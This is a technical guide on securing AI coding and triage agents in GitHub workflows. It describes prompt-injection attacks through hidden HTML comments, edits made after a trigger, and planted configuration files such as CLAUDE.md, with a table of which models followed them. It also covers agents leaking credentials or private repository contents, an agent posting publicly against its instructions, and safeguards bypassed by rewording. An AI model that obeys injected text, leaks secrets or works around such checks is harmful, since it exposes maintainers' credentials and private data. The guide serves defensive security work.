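In June 2026, GitHub released version 7 of its checkout action, which by default refuses to fetch a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` run. It also refuses in a `workflow_run` run if a pull request event started the earlier workflow. GitHub planned to extend the block to all supported major versions on 16 July. Workflows that refer to a major version, such as `actions/checkout@v4`, get the block automatically, while those pinned to an exact version or commit have to be upgraded.

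The block applies even if the workflow fetches the code by its hash. A workflow like CodeQL's corrected example therefore fails on a fork's pull request if it uses a current checkout action. The block is sensible because a hash only guarantees that the code hasn't changed since the approval. Without it, the run could execute harmful code that the maintainer overlooked, using the base repository's credentials.

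Maintainers can turn off the block by setting `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` on the checkout step. GitHub chose the name so reviewers would notice it. The setting exists for jobs such as coverage reports that need a private package registry. A checkout that fails after an update isn't enough reason to add it to an agent's workflow.

The block applies only when the checkout action itself fetches a fork's pull request. A shell command can still fetch the same code, and the action can still check out an unrelated, untrusted repository. The block also doesn't cover runs triggered by `issue_comment`, so a maintainer who starts the review with a comment command instead of a label loses this protection.

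A review agent often doesn't need a copy of the fork. The following workflow checks out the project's own default branch and saves the approved change as a text file. As before, the example omits the limits on credentials.

```yaml
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [labeled]

jobs:
  review:
    if: github.event.label.name == '~review'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      # the check of who added the label goes here, as in FIX
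      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - name: Save the approved change as text
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          BASE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.base.sha }}
          APPROVED: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
        run: |
          gh api "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/compare/$BASE...$APPROVED" \
            -H "Accept: application/vnd.github.diff" > "$RUNNER_TEMP/change.diff"
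      # the agent step follows and reads change.diff
```

The agent can read the surrounding code in the default branch and the proposed change in the file. It can't run the changed code, but an ordinary `pull_request` workflow can test that code without secrets. The change may still contain text aimed at the agent, so the agent's tools need limits too. From 2 December, owners of public repositories also have to allow `pull_request_target` explicitly.

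### Comments that arrive after the trigger

FIX reads an issue and its comments rather than an outsider's code, so there is no commit hash to pin. While the job waits for a runner, anyone can add a comment and the issue's author can edit the original text. Copilot's coding agent had this problem in 2025. According to Proulx, it read the issue about three seconds after a maintainer assigned it, and any edit made in between became part of the task. GitHub has confirmed a fix.

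The usual fix is a time cutoff that excludes comments written or edited after the trigger. This only works if the cutoff is the time of the event whose actor passed the permission check. In August 2026, Jha reported that claude-code-action had used different events for the cutoff and the permission check.

When a label started the action, the action checked the permission of the person named in the original event. To find the time of that event, it searched the issue's history for the newest labelling event with the same label name, but it didn't check who had added the label. A person with the triage role couldn't start the agent, but they could move the cutoff by adding the label again.

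In Jha's test, a maintainer added the label at 10:01, a triager posted a comment at 10:02, and the triager's labelling event followed at 10:03. The action should have used 10:01 as the cutoff and excluded the comment. Instead it used 10:03, so it included the comment while still attributing the run to the maintainer.

Jha tested this in two stages. In the first, Jha ran the released code of version 1.0.185 with simulated GitHub responses, and the comment entered the prompt only when the later event was present. An event for a different label didn't move the cutoff. In the second, Jha used the agent's real tool settings with a local repository. The maintainer's task asked for a value from the discussion, and the pushed commit contained the value from the triager's comment.

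The comment contained no instruction to the agent, so even a model that reliably ignores injected instructions could have used it. The test used a local stand-in for the model service, so it doesn't show how often a live model would use the comment. Exploiting the flaw required a label-triggered workflow that could write to the repository, a triager who acted before the job looked up the history, and a task that the added text could affect.

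Anthropic confirmed the flaw on 13 August and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. As of 24 August, Jha knew of no confirmed fix, so anyone using a label trigger should check the release notes for their version.

Jha prefers to fix this by keeping one event's identity from the permission check to the end of the run. If the action has to search the history, it should accept only an event by the same actor, ignore events after the job was created, and stop if more than one event still fits. Matching the actor alone isn't enough, because the maintainer may add the same label twice.

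The comment-triggered version of FIX can avoid the search, because the event's data includes the time of the maintainer's comment. This step, placed after the permission lookup and the checkout, saves the discussion as of that time:

```yaml
      - name: Save the discussion as of the command
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          NUMBER: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          TITLE: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
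          BODY: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
          CUTOFF: ${{ github.event.comment.created_at }}
        run: |
          printf '%s\n\n%s\n\n' "$TITLE" "$BODY" > "$RUNNER_TEMP/request.txt"
          gh api --paginate "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/issues/$NUMBER/comments" \
            --jq ".[] | select(.updated_at <= \"$CUTOFF\") | .body" \
            >> "$RUNNER_TEMP/request.txt"
```

The title and body come from the event's data, so later edits don't affect them. If the cutoff were missing, the comparison would exclude every comment. The step is useful only if the agent reads this file and has no tool for fetching the issue again, since that would return the current discussion.

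A cutoff can't exclude an edit made just before the trigger, while the maintainer was still looking at the old text. When this matters, the maintainer can restate the request in the comment and have FIX pass only that comment to the agent. This takes a few minutes longer.

### Text the approver can't see

Even if nothing changes after the approval, the agent may receive more text than the maintainer saw. In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan published a set of attacks called "Comment and Control", which he found with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attacks affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent.

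In the Copilot case, a person assigned the agent an issue after reading only its visible text. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the issue also contained instructions hidden in an HTML comment, and Copilot followed them and disclosed four credentials. The attack got past all three protections GitHub had added to the agent's environment, including a network firewall. GitHub at first described the finding as a known limitation of the architecture, but later reopened the report and paid Guan $500.

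GitHub now states in its documentation on the agent's risks that it filters hidden characters and doesn't pass on text in HTML comments. This conflicts with the April finding, unless GitHub added the filter afterwards or the filter missed the route Guan used. A maintainer can check by putting a harmless hidden sentence in an issue in a test repository, assigning the issue to Copilot and looking for the sentence in the session log.

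GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a cleaning step in GitHub Agentic Workflows that replaces the angle brackets of HTML tags and comments with round ones. This stops the text from working as HTML, but the words inside a hidden comment still reach the agent, and the maintainer still can't see them on the issue's page. The tool saves the full prompt with each run, which helps explain an odd result afterwards but comes too late to inform the approval.

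FIX's maintainers have two ways to close this gap. They can remove HTML comments from the saved discussion before the agent reads it. This loses little, because most of them are leftover instructions from issue templates, though a bug report about HTML may lose a relevant line. They can also show the approver the saved file as plain text, for instance in the summary of a job that runs before an environment's approval. This also reveals other hidden material, such as image descriptions, but it works only if the agent then receives exactly that file.

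### Filtering by author

A maintainer who approves work on an issue usually means to approve the issue, not everything the agent finds while working on it. The agent might search for similar bugs and read other discussions that no maintainer has checked. Integrity filtering in GitHub Agentic Workflows limits this by removing content whose author or history doesn't meet a minimum level of trust.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter doesn't look for suspicious wording because attackers can change their wording, and a stricter wording check blocks more harmless text.

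The filter sits in a gateway between the agent and GitHub. When the agent requests issues or comments, the gateway assigns a level to each item and drops those below the minimum before the model receives them. GitHub defines these levels:

| Level | Content that qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits in the default branch |
| `approved` | Content by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from branches in a public base repository; everything in a private repository |
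| `unapproved` | Content by contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Content by everyone else |
| `blocked` | Content by accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

A workflow in a public repository uses `approved` as its minimum unless the maintainers choose another level. Private repositories have no filter by default. The gateway logs each item it removes, so maintainers can see whether the agent missed something it needed.

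With the default, FIX couldn't fetch a stranger's bug report at all. A maintainer can raise a single issue to `approved` by adding a label from the `approval-labels` list:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["example/project"]
    min-integrity: approved
    approval-labels: ["~vetted"]
```

`~vetted` shouldn't be the label that starts FIX. FIX removes its trigger label at the beginning of the run, so the issue would drop back to its original level before the agent fetched it. A separate `~vetted` label stays on the issue, but it can become stale. GitHub's rules check whether the label is present and don't compare the current text with the version the maintainer read. Maintainers should therefore remove `~vetted` when the work is finished or when the author edits the issue.

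An optional feature lets trusted people raise or lower an item's trust level with an emoji reaction. This is useful for comments, which can't have labels. For example, a maintainer could approve the two helpful comments in a long discussion and leave the rest hidden from the agent. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart counts as approval, so everyone on the team has to know that a friendly reaction can make an item visible to the agent.

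How well the filter works depends on how closely GitHub's categories match who the project trusts. `approved` includes collaborators, and a triager is a collaborator, so the filter wouldn't have removed the comment in Jha's test. `approved` also includes Dependabot, whose pull requests an outsider can sometimes influence. GitHub Next points out that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker posts from it counts as approved.

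It also covers only what the agent requests from GitHub through the gateway. The workflow can put the text of the triggering issue directly in the prompt, and files from a checkout are already on the runner's disk. Steps that run before the agent go through a similar filter, which applies the minimum level but ignores the lists of labels and users. If such a step collects issues for the prompt, an issue from a blocked user may still reach the agent.

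TRIAGE gains little from the filter. GitHub Next suggests the `unapproved` setting for sorting issues, but that would exclude people with no history in the project, and many first bug reports come from them. If TRIAGE's agent has to fetch the issue itself, the filter must be set to `none`. GitHub advises reviewing the output of a workflow with that setting before it takes effect, but for TRIAGE it is enough to check the output against the five permitted labels.

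### Configuration files in an unmerged branch

An outsider's pull request can also include the files that hold an agent's standing instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md`. If the workflow checks out the pull request before starting the agent, the agent follows the outsider's version of these files, even though the maintainer approved only a review of the code.

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to measure the effect. For each run, it creates a new public repository on GitHub, installs a real workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, and waits for the run to finish. It then inspects the result and deletes the repository. The team tested eleven attack scenarios on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. They ran each combination of scenario, workflow and model five times.

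Live runs matter because an attack's outcome depends on how GitHub behaves as well as on the model. The team compared its results with three benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the best benchmark missed 10 and the other two missed all 14. Live runs also exposed a false positive. An attack suggested by a language model worked from the repository owner's account, but from a fork the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves empty a field that the workflow checks.

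The configuration-file attacks tried to make the agent disclose a credential or overlook a security flaw in the same pull request. To hide the flaw, the attack added a file that marked this kind of code as outside the review's scope. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

The table shows how many attacks worked against each model. It leaves out an attack that only runs up the project's bill.

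| Model | Attacks in a configuration file | Attacks in pull request or issue text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

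Seven of the nine models followed instructions in a configuration file, while six resisted every instruction in the text of a pull request or issue. The most direct evidence comes from pairs of tests that differed only in where the instruction appeared. In 10 of the 14 pairs for the seven vulnerable models, the model followed the instruction in the configuration file but not in the pull request's text.

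All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently, but the table gives no reason to expect an upgrade to solve the problem. The newest Claude and GPT models tested resisted both attacks, while the newest Gemini model followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend.

For each combination on GitHub, all five runs had the same result, which is unusual for language models. To test whether the exact wording mattered, the team had another model rewrite two of the attacks ten times for each location and ran the new versions against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version in a configuration file worked, and every version in the pull request's text failed. Five runs are still a small sample, and according to the paper's confidence intervals, an attack that failed all five times could have a true success rate of up to 43%.

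The results also depend on how the workflow gets its model key. The Claude and Codex review workflows ran on `pull_request`. With GitHub's default settings, a `pull_request` run from a public fork would have no key, so the agent couldn't work. The findings for these two workflows therefore matter mainly to projects that provide the key another way, such as through a more privileged trigger. The team switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` because of the missing key.

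Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both attacks worked in all five runs on both platforms when placed in a configuration file, as they had on GitHub. When placed in the pull request's text, both failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the attack on the credential worked in all five runs and the attack on the review worked in one. The team suspects that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the operator's instructions from the contributor's text, but didn't confirm this. The team wrote the workflows for both platforms itself, so the results are weak evidence about the platforms' own AI products.

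The fix is to load configuration files only from a branch the project trusts. The review workflow above does this by checking out the default branch and giving the agent the proposed change as text. If the change adds a `CLAUDE.md`, the agent reads the file as material under review. The file could still influence a weak model, but it no longer has the authority of project instructions.

If the agent needs the outsider's full code on disk, the workflow can replace the configuration files with the base branch's versions before the agent starts. Anthropic's claude-code-action now does this for project configuration when it works on a pull request. Maintainers who rely on this should confirm that their version includes it, particularly if they pin the action.

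Removing every Markdown file from the checkout also stopped these attacks in the team's tests, but the agent then can't review documentation. This defense may also miss files in other formats. Gemini's command-line tool loads custom commands from TOML files, and claude-code-action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these formats, but they warn that each release of an agent can add new ones. An update can therefore make a list of files to remove incomplete, while a workflow that keeps the outsider's branch off the disk doesn't need a list.

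## Limiting what the agent's credentials can do

Even if the agent reads exactly the text a maintainer approved, that text may mislead it. The resulting harm depends on which credentials the agent can reach. Least privilege means giving each job only the rights its task needs. On GitHub, this starts with the job token, since every job gets one.

### What the job token covers

GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job. According to GitHub, the token's permissions are limited to the repository that contains the workflow, so it gives no access to the organisation's other private repositories. The token expires when the job finishes, which can take up to 6 hours on GitHub's own runners. On a project's own machines, a job can run for up to five days, but GitHub can refresh the token for only 24 hours.

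All steps in a job share this token. An action can read it from the `github.token` context even if the workflow never passes it, so leaving it out of the agent step's settings doesn't withhold it. Maintainers have to restrict the token itself with the `permissions` key.

The `permissions` key can go at the top of the workflow file, where it applies to every job, or inside a single job. Each line under it sets one area, such as `issues` or `contents` (code, branches and releases), to `read`, `write` or `none`. When the key is present, any area it doesn't list gets no access. GitHub notes that the only exception is `metadata`, which covers basic facts about the repository and is always readable. An empty block, `permissions: {}`, removes access to everything except `metadata`.

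If a workflow has no `permissions` key, the token gets the default from the settings. *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, a page of GitHub's documentation, lists two possible defaults and the most that a pull request from a public fork can get. These are some of the values:

| Area | Permissive default | Restricted default | Pull request from a public fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contents` | Read and write | Read | Read |
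| `issues` | Read and write | None | Read |
| `pull-requests` | Read and write | None | Read |
| `packages` | Read and write | Read | Read |
| `id-token` | None | None | None |

An organisation can impose the restricted default on all its repositories. This protects workflows that omit the `permissions` key, but a workflow file can still set broader permissions. GitHub starts from the default, applies the workflow's permissions and then the job's, and finally removes write access if the run comes from a fork, unless the repository is private and its administrators have allowed write access for such runs.

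According to GitHub, the "Set up job" section of a run's log lists the permissions the token had. An auditor should read that list, because the workflow file alone doesn't show which default applied.

### Permissions for TRIAGE

The hurried version of TRIAGE could write to issues, code and pull requests. It needs only one of these, and only in its second job:

```yaml
permissions: {}

jobs:
  choose:
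    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    # the model reads the issue and returns one label

  label:
    needs: choose
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    # a script checks the label and adds it
```

The first line removes all access that a job doesn't request for itself. It also covers jobs added later, which would otherwise get the repository's default access.

The `choose` job has no permissions because it doesn't need any. The issue's title and body arrive in the event's data, and the call to the model uses a separate key. If the maintainers use an agent that fetches the issue itself, they should add `issues: read` to this job.

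The `label` job needs `issues: write` to add a label. GitHub has no narrower permission for labels, so the token also allows editing, closing or commenting on any issue in the repository. That is tolerable in a job that only runs a short script with five permitted labels, but it would be a poor choice for `choose`, where a stranger's text reaches the model.

### Permissions for FIX

FIX has to push a branch and open a pull request. The label-triggered version also removes the label it has used:

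```yaml
permissions: {}

jobs:
  fix:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: write
      pull-requests: write
      issues: write
```

`contents: write` allows the push. It applies to every branch that no rule protects, and to tags and releases, so the project should protect its main branch and release tags before giving an agent's job this permission. It also lets the job send a `repository_dispatch` event, so FIX's agent could start any workflow triggered by that event.

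`pull-requests: write` allows FIX to open the pull request, and also to approve one if the repository's settings let workflows do so.

The workflow needs `issues: write` only to remove the label. The comment-triggered version can use `issues: read`, which is enough to fetch the discussion. The check on the person who started the run needs no entry under `permissions`, because the permission lookup uses `metadata`.

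The block omits `actions: write`, so the agent can't start a workflow through `workflow_dispatch` or approve a run that is waiting for a maintainer. It also omits `id-token: write`, so the agent can't obtain cloud credentials. The job token can't change workflow files either, because GitHub offers no permission for that.

FIX's agent still holds a powerful token while it reads strangers' text. Microsoft found a similar weakness in a public workflow in a fork of a documentation project, where the agent could search and read files and open pull requests. In response to an issue that looked like a feature request, the agent proposed a change with hidden HTML that would have run a script in visitors' browsers if merged. Microsoft believes the person who wrote the issue was using the fork to test what worked. That person didn't need write access because the agent's tools provided it.

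Since permissions apply to whole jobs, the only way to keep these rights from the agent is to put the write operations in a separate job. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this by default. Its strict mode rejects any workflow file that gives the agent write permissions, and GitHub gives the separate write jobs the same rights as in the blocks above: `issues: write` for a label, and `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write` for a pull request. Jobs that maintainers add themselves can have other permissions, as GitHub explains, so they need to be reviewed separately.

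### When the job token isn't enough

Some tasks need access to a second repository, a cloud service or a package registry. Maintainers can then choose among several credentials:

| Credential | What it can reach | When it expires | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job token | The workflow's own repository | When the job ends | The job's permissions until then |
| Personal access token | Whatever its owner selected, possibly many private repositories | On a date the owner chose, or never | Actions in the owner's name until someone revokes it |
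| App installation token | Repositories where the App is installed | After an hour | The App's access for the rest of that hour |
| Cloud credential through OIDC | Whatever the provider grants to that job | After a period the provider sets, often an hour | The granted access for that period |

A personal access token is the easiest to set up, since a maintainer only has to create it and store it as a secret, but its theft also does the most damage. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, October 2026) describes attackers who used stolen GitHub tokens to extract secrets from private repositories. GitHub holds some malicious workflows for approval, but not in private repositories. One leaked token can therefore expose a project's other credentials.

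An App installation token lasts 60 minutes (Aradhyula, 2026, *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent*), and the step that requests it can limit it to fewer repositories and permissions than the App has. However, the workflow needs the App's private key to request a token, and that key doesn't expire after an hour. The security company GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys that still worked, some with admin access (Mascellino, 2026, *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*). The key should therefore stay out of any job that runs an agent.

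Limiting an App to selected repositories also doesn't remove its access to public ones. Haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points out that an App's credentials give it the same access to public repositories as any logged-in user, so a misled agent could publish private data there. This is a personal blog post and a weak source, but the claim is consistent with the claude-code-action flaw, in which an unknown App could open issues in other people's repositories. The post also warns that a personal access token may let the agent create a new public repository.

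OpenID Connect (OIDC) lets a job get cloud credentials without storing a long-lived secret. A job with the permission `id-token: write` can request a signed statement from GitHub of which repository, branch and environment it belongs to. The cloud provider checks the signature and returns a short-lived credential if the statement satisfies a rule the maintainers set. Despite its name, `id-token: write` does not grant write access to the repository.

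If that rule accepts any job in the repository, an agent in a job with `id-token: write` can request the credential too. For a release, the rule should accept only jobs that use the `release` environment, so that nobody can obtain the credential without the approval that environment requires.

### Where credentials are on the runner

A workflow can pass a secret to one step and still expose it to another. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows, notes that everything in an ordinary Actions job runs in the same trust domain. Tokens are in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. An agent with a shell can search these files, SSH keys, logs and the operating system's records of running processes.

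When a workflow file sets a secret as an environment variable for a whole job, every step can read it, including the agent's. Setting it only on the step that uses it is an easy improvement.

The checkout step saves its copy of the job token so that later Git commands can push without asking for a password. Older versions write the token into the repository's `.git/config` file, while versions since 6 put it in a separate file in the runner's temporary directory. One setting turns this off:

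```yaml
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
```

Later Git commands then can't push unless the workflow gives them a token. For FIX, that means supplying it in a step after the agent finishes. This is still weaker than using a separate job, because the agent may have changed files or programs that the later step uses. The token also remains in the runner's memory, where the agent could read it, because commands on GitHub's hosted Linux runners can get administrator rights without a password. The setting removes only the copy that is easiest to find, so the `permissions` block still has to limit what the agent can do with any other copy it finds.

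Secrets in the agent's own process are easy to overlook. When an agent runs a shell command, the command normally inherits a copy of the agent's environment variables. An action can remove the secrets from that copy, but they stay in the agent's process, which needs the key it uses to call the model.

Microsoft's June 2026 case study describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs shell commands and removed secrets from its environment. The action turned this protection on automatically when a workflow admitted people without write access. But the tool that reads files ran inside the agent's own process, without that isolation, and could open the Linux file that lists the process's environment variables. In Microsoft's lab, an outsider's text led the agent to read the model key from that file.

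GitHub's secret scanner, which hides credentials it recognises in logs and comments, missed the key because the agent had altered it first. Such filters can recognise a secret only in forms their makers anticipated.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to sensitive process files. A maintainer would have struggled to find it by testing. Microsoft's first attempt, an hour of automated analysis from inside the runner, found nothing. The researchers succeeded only after they gave the model the source code and directed its work. Maintainers are safer assuming that an agent can read any secret in its own process.

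### Keeping the model key away from the agent

An agent can call its model without holding the key that the call requires. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner, and a proxy in a separate container holds the key. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a credential, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer. A second trusted container holds the credentials for the agent's other tools, and a firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can contact.

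According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, the agent therefore can't leak these tokens. The keys can still be misused during the run, because GitHub warns in its description of the architecture that the proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. A misled agent could also run up charges, though it couldn't take the key and use it later. A spending limit at the provider covers most of the remaining risk.

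Coding agents need compilers and other programs, so GitHub makes the runner's files visible inside the agent's container and hides selected paths. In one mode, the agent can also read and write the runner's home directory, where many command-line tools save their logins. If an earlier step logs in to a package registry, it may leave a credential there. It is better to log in after the agent has finished, in another job.

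Another option is to store no model key. GitHub announced in June (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026) that agentic workflows can call Copilot with the job token, and that the organisation is billed for the calls. The workflow needs the permission `copilot-requests: write`, and GitHub then ignores any stored Copilot token for model calls. For Claude and Gemini, GitHub supports identity federation, which works like OIDC and replaces the stored key with a short-lived credential.

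Projects that start an agent through an ordinary action usually have neither a proxy nor federation. Microsoft advises them to use a separate key for each workflow and environment. If TRIAGE's key leaks, the maintainers can then revoke it without stopping FIX. Microsoft also advises watching for use from unfamiliar addresses and sudden increases in use.

### GitLost and the risk of read access

Even a read-only token can expose private data, because an agent can publish what it reads. On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma Security disclosed a case it called GitLost. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow, built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, that started when someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue and replied in a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. An issue that looked like a routine business request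 led the agent to fetch a private repository's README file and post the contents publicly.

The agent's access to the private repository came from a separate personal access token, not from the workflow's `permissions` block. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the block in the published file gave the agent read access to the code, issues and pull requests of one repository, and that the only change it could make was to post a comment. The researchers had created the token, which also allowed only reading.

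The two accounts differ on who started the run. Levi writes that an automation assigned the issue, but according to mcp.directory, the researchers assigned it themselves. The difference matters because an outsider can't assign an issue. Levi's claim that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait is true where new issues are assigned automatically or where maintainers routinely assign them. Either way, an actor check would pass if a trusted person or an approved bot made the assignment.

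GitHub's tool includes safeguards against such disclosures. After repeated attempts, Levi got past them with a small change in wording, but doesn't report how many attempts failed. According to mcp.directory, the configuration controlled which repositories the agent could read and what kinds of action it could take, but nothing checked whether an allowed comment contained text from a private repository.

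Several developers objected that GitLost did not expose a flaw in GitHub. The researchers had given an agent a token for private repositories and let it answer questions in public, although GitHub's documentation already advised against broad access. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that real organisations probably have similar tokens. Both points are reasonable. GitLost didn't break GitHub's access controls, and nobody has measured how many organisations are set up this way, but one token for a whole organisation is convenient enough that some surely are.

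The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub hadn't answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, or added a warning that Noma proposed for the documentation. The news site Forkast later reported that GitHub had issued no advisory or statement but had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from the security vendor Kiteworks, also mentions the update.

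Read access is therefore a form of authority, because strangers who can influence an agent that replies in public may be able to read anything it can read. Microsoft recommends that a workflow never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. This rule would have excluded GitLost's configuration. FIX combines all three when it reads a stranger's issue, so it needs a maintainer's decision before the run and a review afterwards.

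The simplest fix for GitLost is to use the job token, which can't read the organisation's other private repositories. If an agent needs a second repository, the maintainers can create a token that can read only that repository's code, and send the agent's answers to a private channel. The shorthand `permissions: read-all` can be risky even in a public repository, because it includes `security-events: read`, which gives access to alerts about flaws that the project may not have fixed yet.

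Agents can also disclose private data without an attacker. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, September 2026) describes a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. An agent may ignore or misunderstand an instruction not to publish, but it can't use a permission that its token lacks. A private project should therefore not give its agent any credential that can write to public repositories.

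### The Cline incident and shared caches

A job with a narrow token can still affect things outside that token's scope. Cline, the coding-agent company, learned this when someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on 17 February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's own account of the incident, known as Clinejection.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that used claude-code-action to sort new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and the agent could run shell commands. Its job token had read access to the repository and write access to issues, so it couldn't push code. Cline later found no unauthorised commits.

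However, the workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared a build cache with the nightly release workflow. A build cache stores files from one run for later runs to reuse. On GitHub, any workflow in the repository can use the cache, even if its file never mentions caching, and the `permissions` block doesn't control this. Existing entries can't be changed, but GitHub deletes entries when the cache exceeds 10 GB, and new ones can then replace them. The release workflow restored files from this cache and ran them in a job that had the publishing credentials.

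The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the workflows within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the tool. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Eight days later, someone used that token to publish the new version.

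The damage was small. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed another, legitimate program. Cline replaced it after about eight hours, but the same access would have allowed a harmful release. Rizwan attributes the token's exposure to the shared cache but doesn't include a log of the theft.

Cline has since removed the triage workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm only through OIDC and keeps no long-lived npm tokens. It also checks whether an old credential still works by testing it, rather than relying on a management page.

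OIDC would have prevented the release on 17 February, because there would have been no lasting token to use eight days later. But harmful files from the shared cache could still have run inside the nightly job and used the short-lived credential while it was valid.

TRIAGE can avoid this risk because its model needs no shell. FIX needs to run tests, and both its versions run on the default branch, so its agent could affect that branch's cache, as Cline's did. Turning off caching in FIX's workflow file wouldn't prevent this, so the release workflow has to build everything from the reviewed source without restoring a cache. If the project uses its own machines as runners, it should also keep releases off any machine where an agent has run, because files left on the disk can affect later jobs.

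## Letting the agent propose and a separate job act

TRIAGE has to accept issues from strangers, so its maintainers can't rely on checking who started a run. They can still limit what a stranger's text can change by using a staged write, in which the agent only proposes a change and a separate job carries it out. The agent's job has at most read access to the repository, and it passes on a structured request, such as adding the label `bug`. The write job holds the write token and contains no model. It checks the request against fixed rules, then carries it out or rejects it.

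The design assumes that a stranger may control the request completely. It is safe if every request the rules accept would be harmless even if a stranger had written it. Maintainers therefore have to judge a short list of permitted changes, which is much easier than predicting how a model will react to the next issue.

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses this design for the changes its agents make and calls the agents' requests "safe outputs". The setting `staged: true` only turns on the preview mode mentioned earlier, despite its name.

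### From a Markdown file to a change on GitHub

Before any run, the command `gh aw compile` turns the maintainer's Markdown file into a `.lock.yml` file that GitHub Actions can execute. According to GitHub, the compiler checks the settings against a schema, accepts only expressions from a fixed list, and replaces each action's version tag with an exact commit hash. It also stores a hash of the settings, which the workflow checks before running to detect changes made after compilation. These checks don't stop someone who can edit the source and recompile it, so code owners should review both files.

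When an issue arrives, the workflow checks the actor's role, cleans the issue's text and starts the agent's job. The agent reads from GitHub through one tool server and requests changes through another. If the agent requests a label, the second server checks that the request has the right fields and adds the request to a file as one line. The agent gets a confirmation, although nothing on GitHub has changed yet. At the end, the job uploads the file as an artifact, which GitHub stores with the run. GitHub's specification forbids passing requests through environment variables, network connections or a shared disk, because artifacts have access controls and leave a record.

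A threat-detection job then downloads the requests, any code changes and the workflow's prompt. By default, it passes them to a model that checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model returns true or false for each. If any value is true, or if the job fails, the workflow stops and nothing changes. The detector can also return a warning, which lets the output through. If that output is a pull request, the write job then adds a review requesting changes.

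The write job processes the agent's requests in a fixed order before it calls GitHub. It checks their format, counts the requests of each type, cleans their text, checks links and target repositories where those rules apply, and resolves references between requests. If the agent has made more requests of one type than the limit allows, the specification requires the job to reject all of them, so that it doesn't leave a task half done.

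| Step | What decides the result |
|---|---|
| Compiling the workflow | Fixed rules |
| Checking the actor's role and cleaning the text | Fixed rules |
| Choosing which changes to request | A model |
| Recording the requests | Fixed rules |
| Threat detection | A model by default, plus any scanners the maintainers add |
| Applying the changes | Fixed rules |

The detector is the weakest of the checks. Like the agent, it reads material that the stranger may have influenced, and by default it uses the same AI engine, so wording that misleads the agent could also mislead the detector. GitHub doesn't state how often the detector misses a threat. Maintainers can add conventional scanners, such as one that recognises credentials, or set `engine: false` and use only those scanners. Detection may catch some attacks that the rules allow, but the rules should be strict enough to keep the workflow safe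 even if the detector approves everything.

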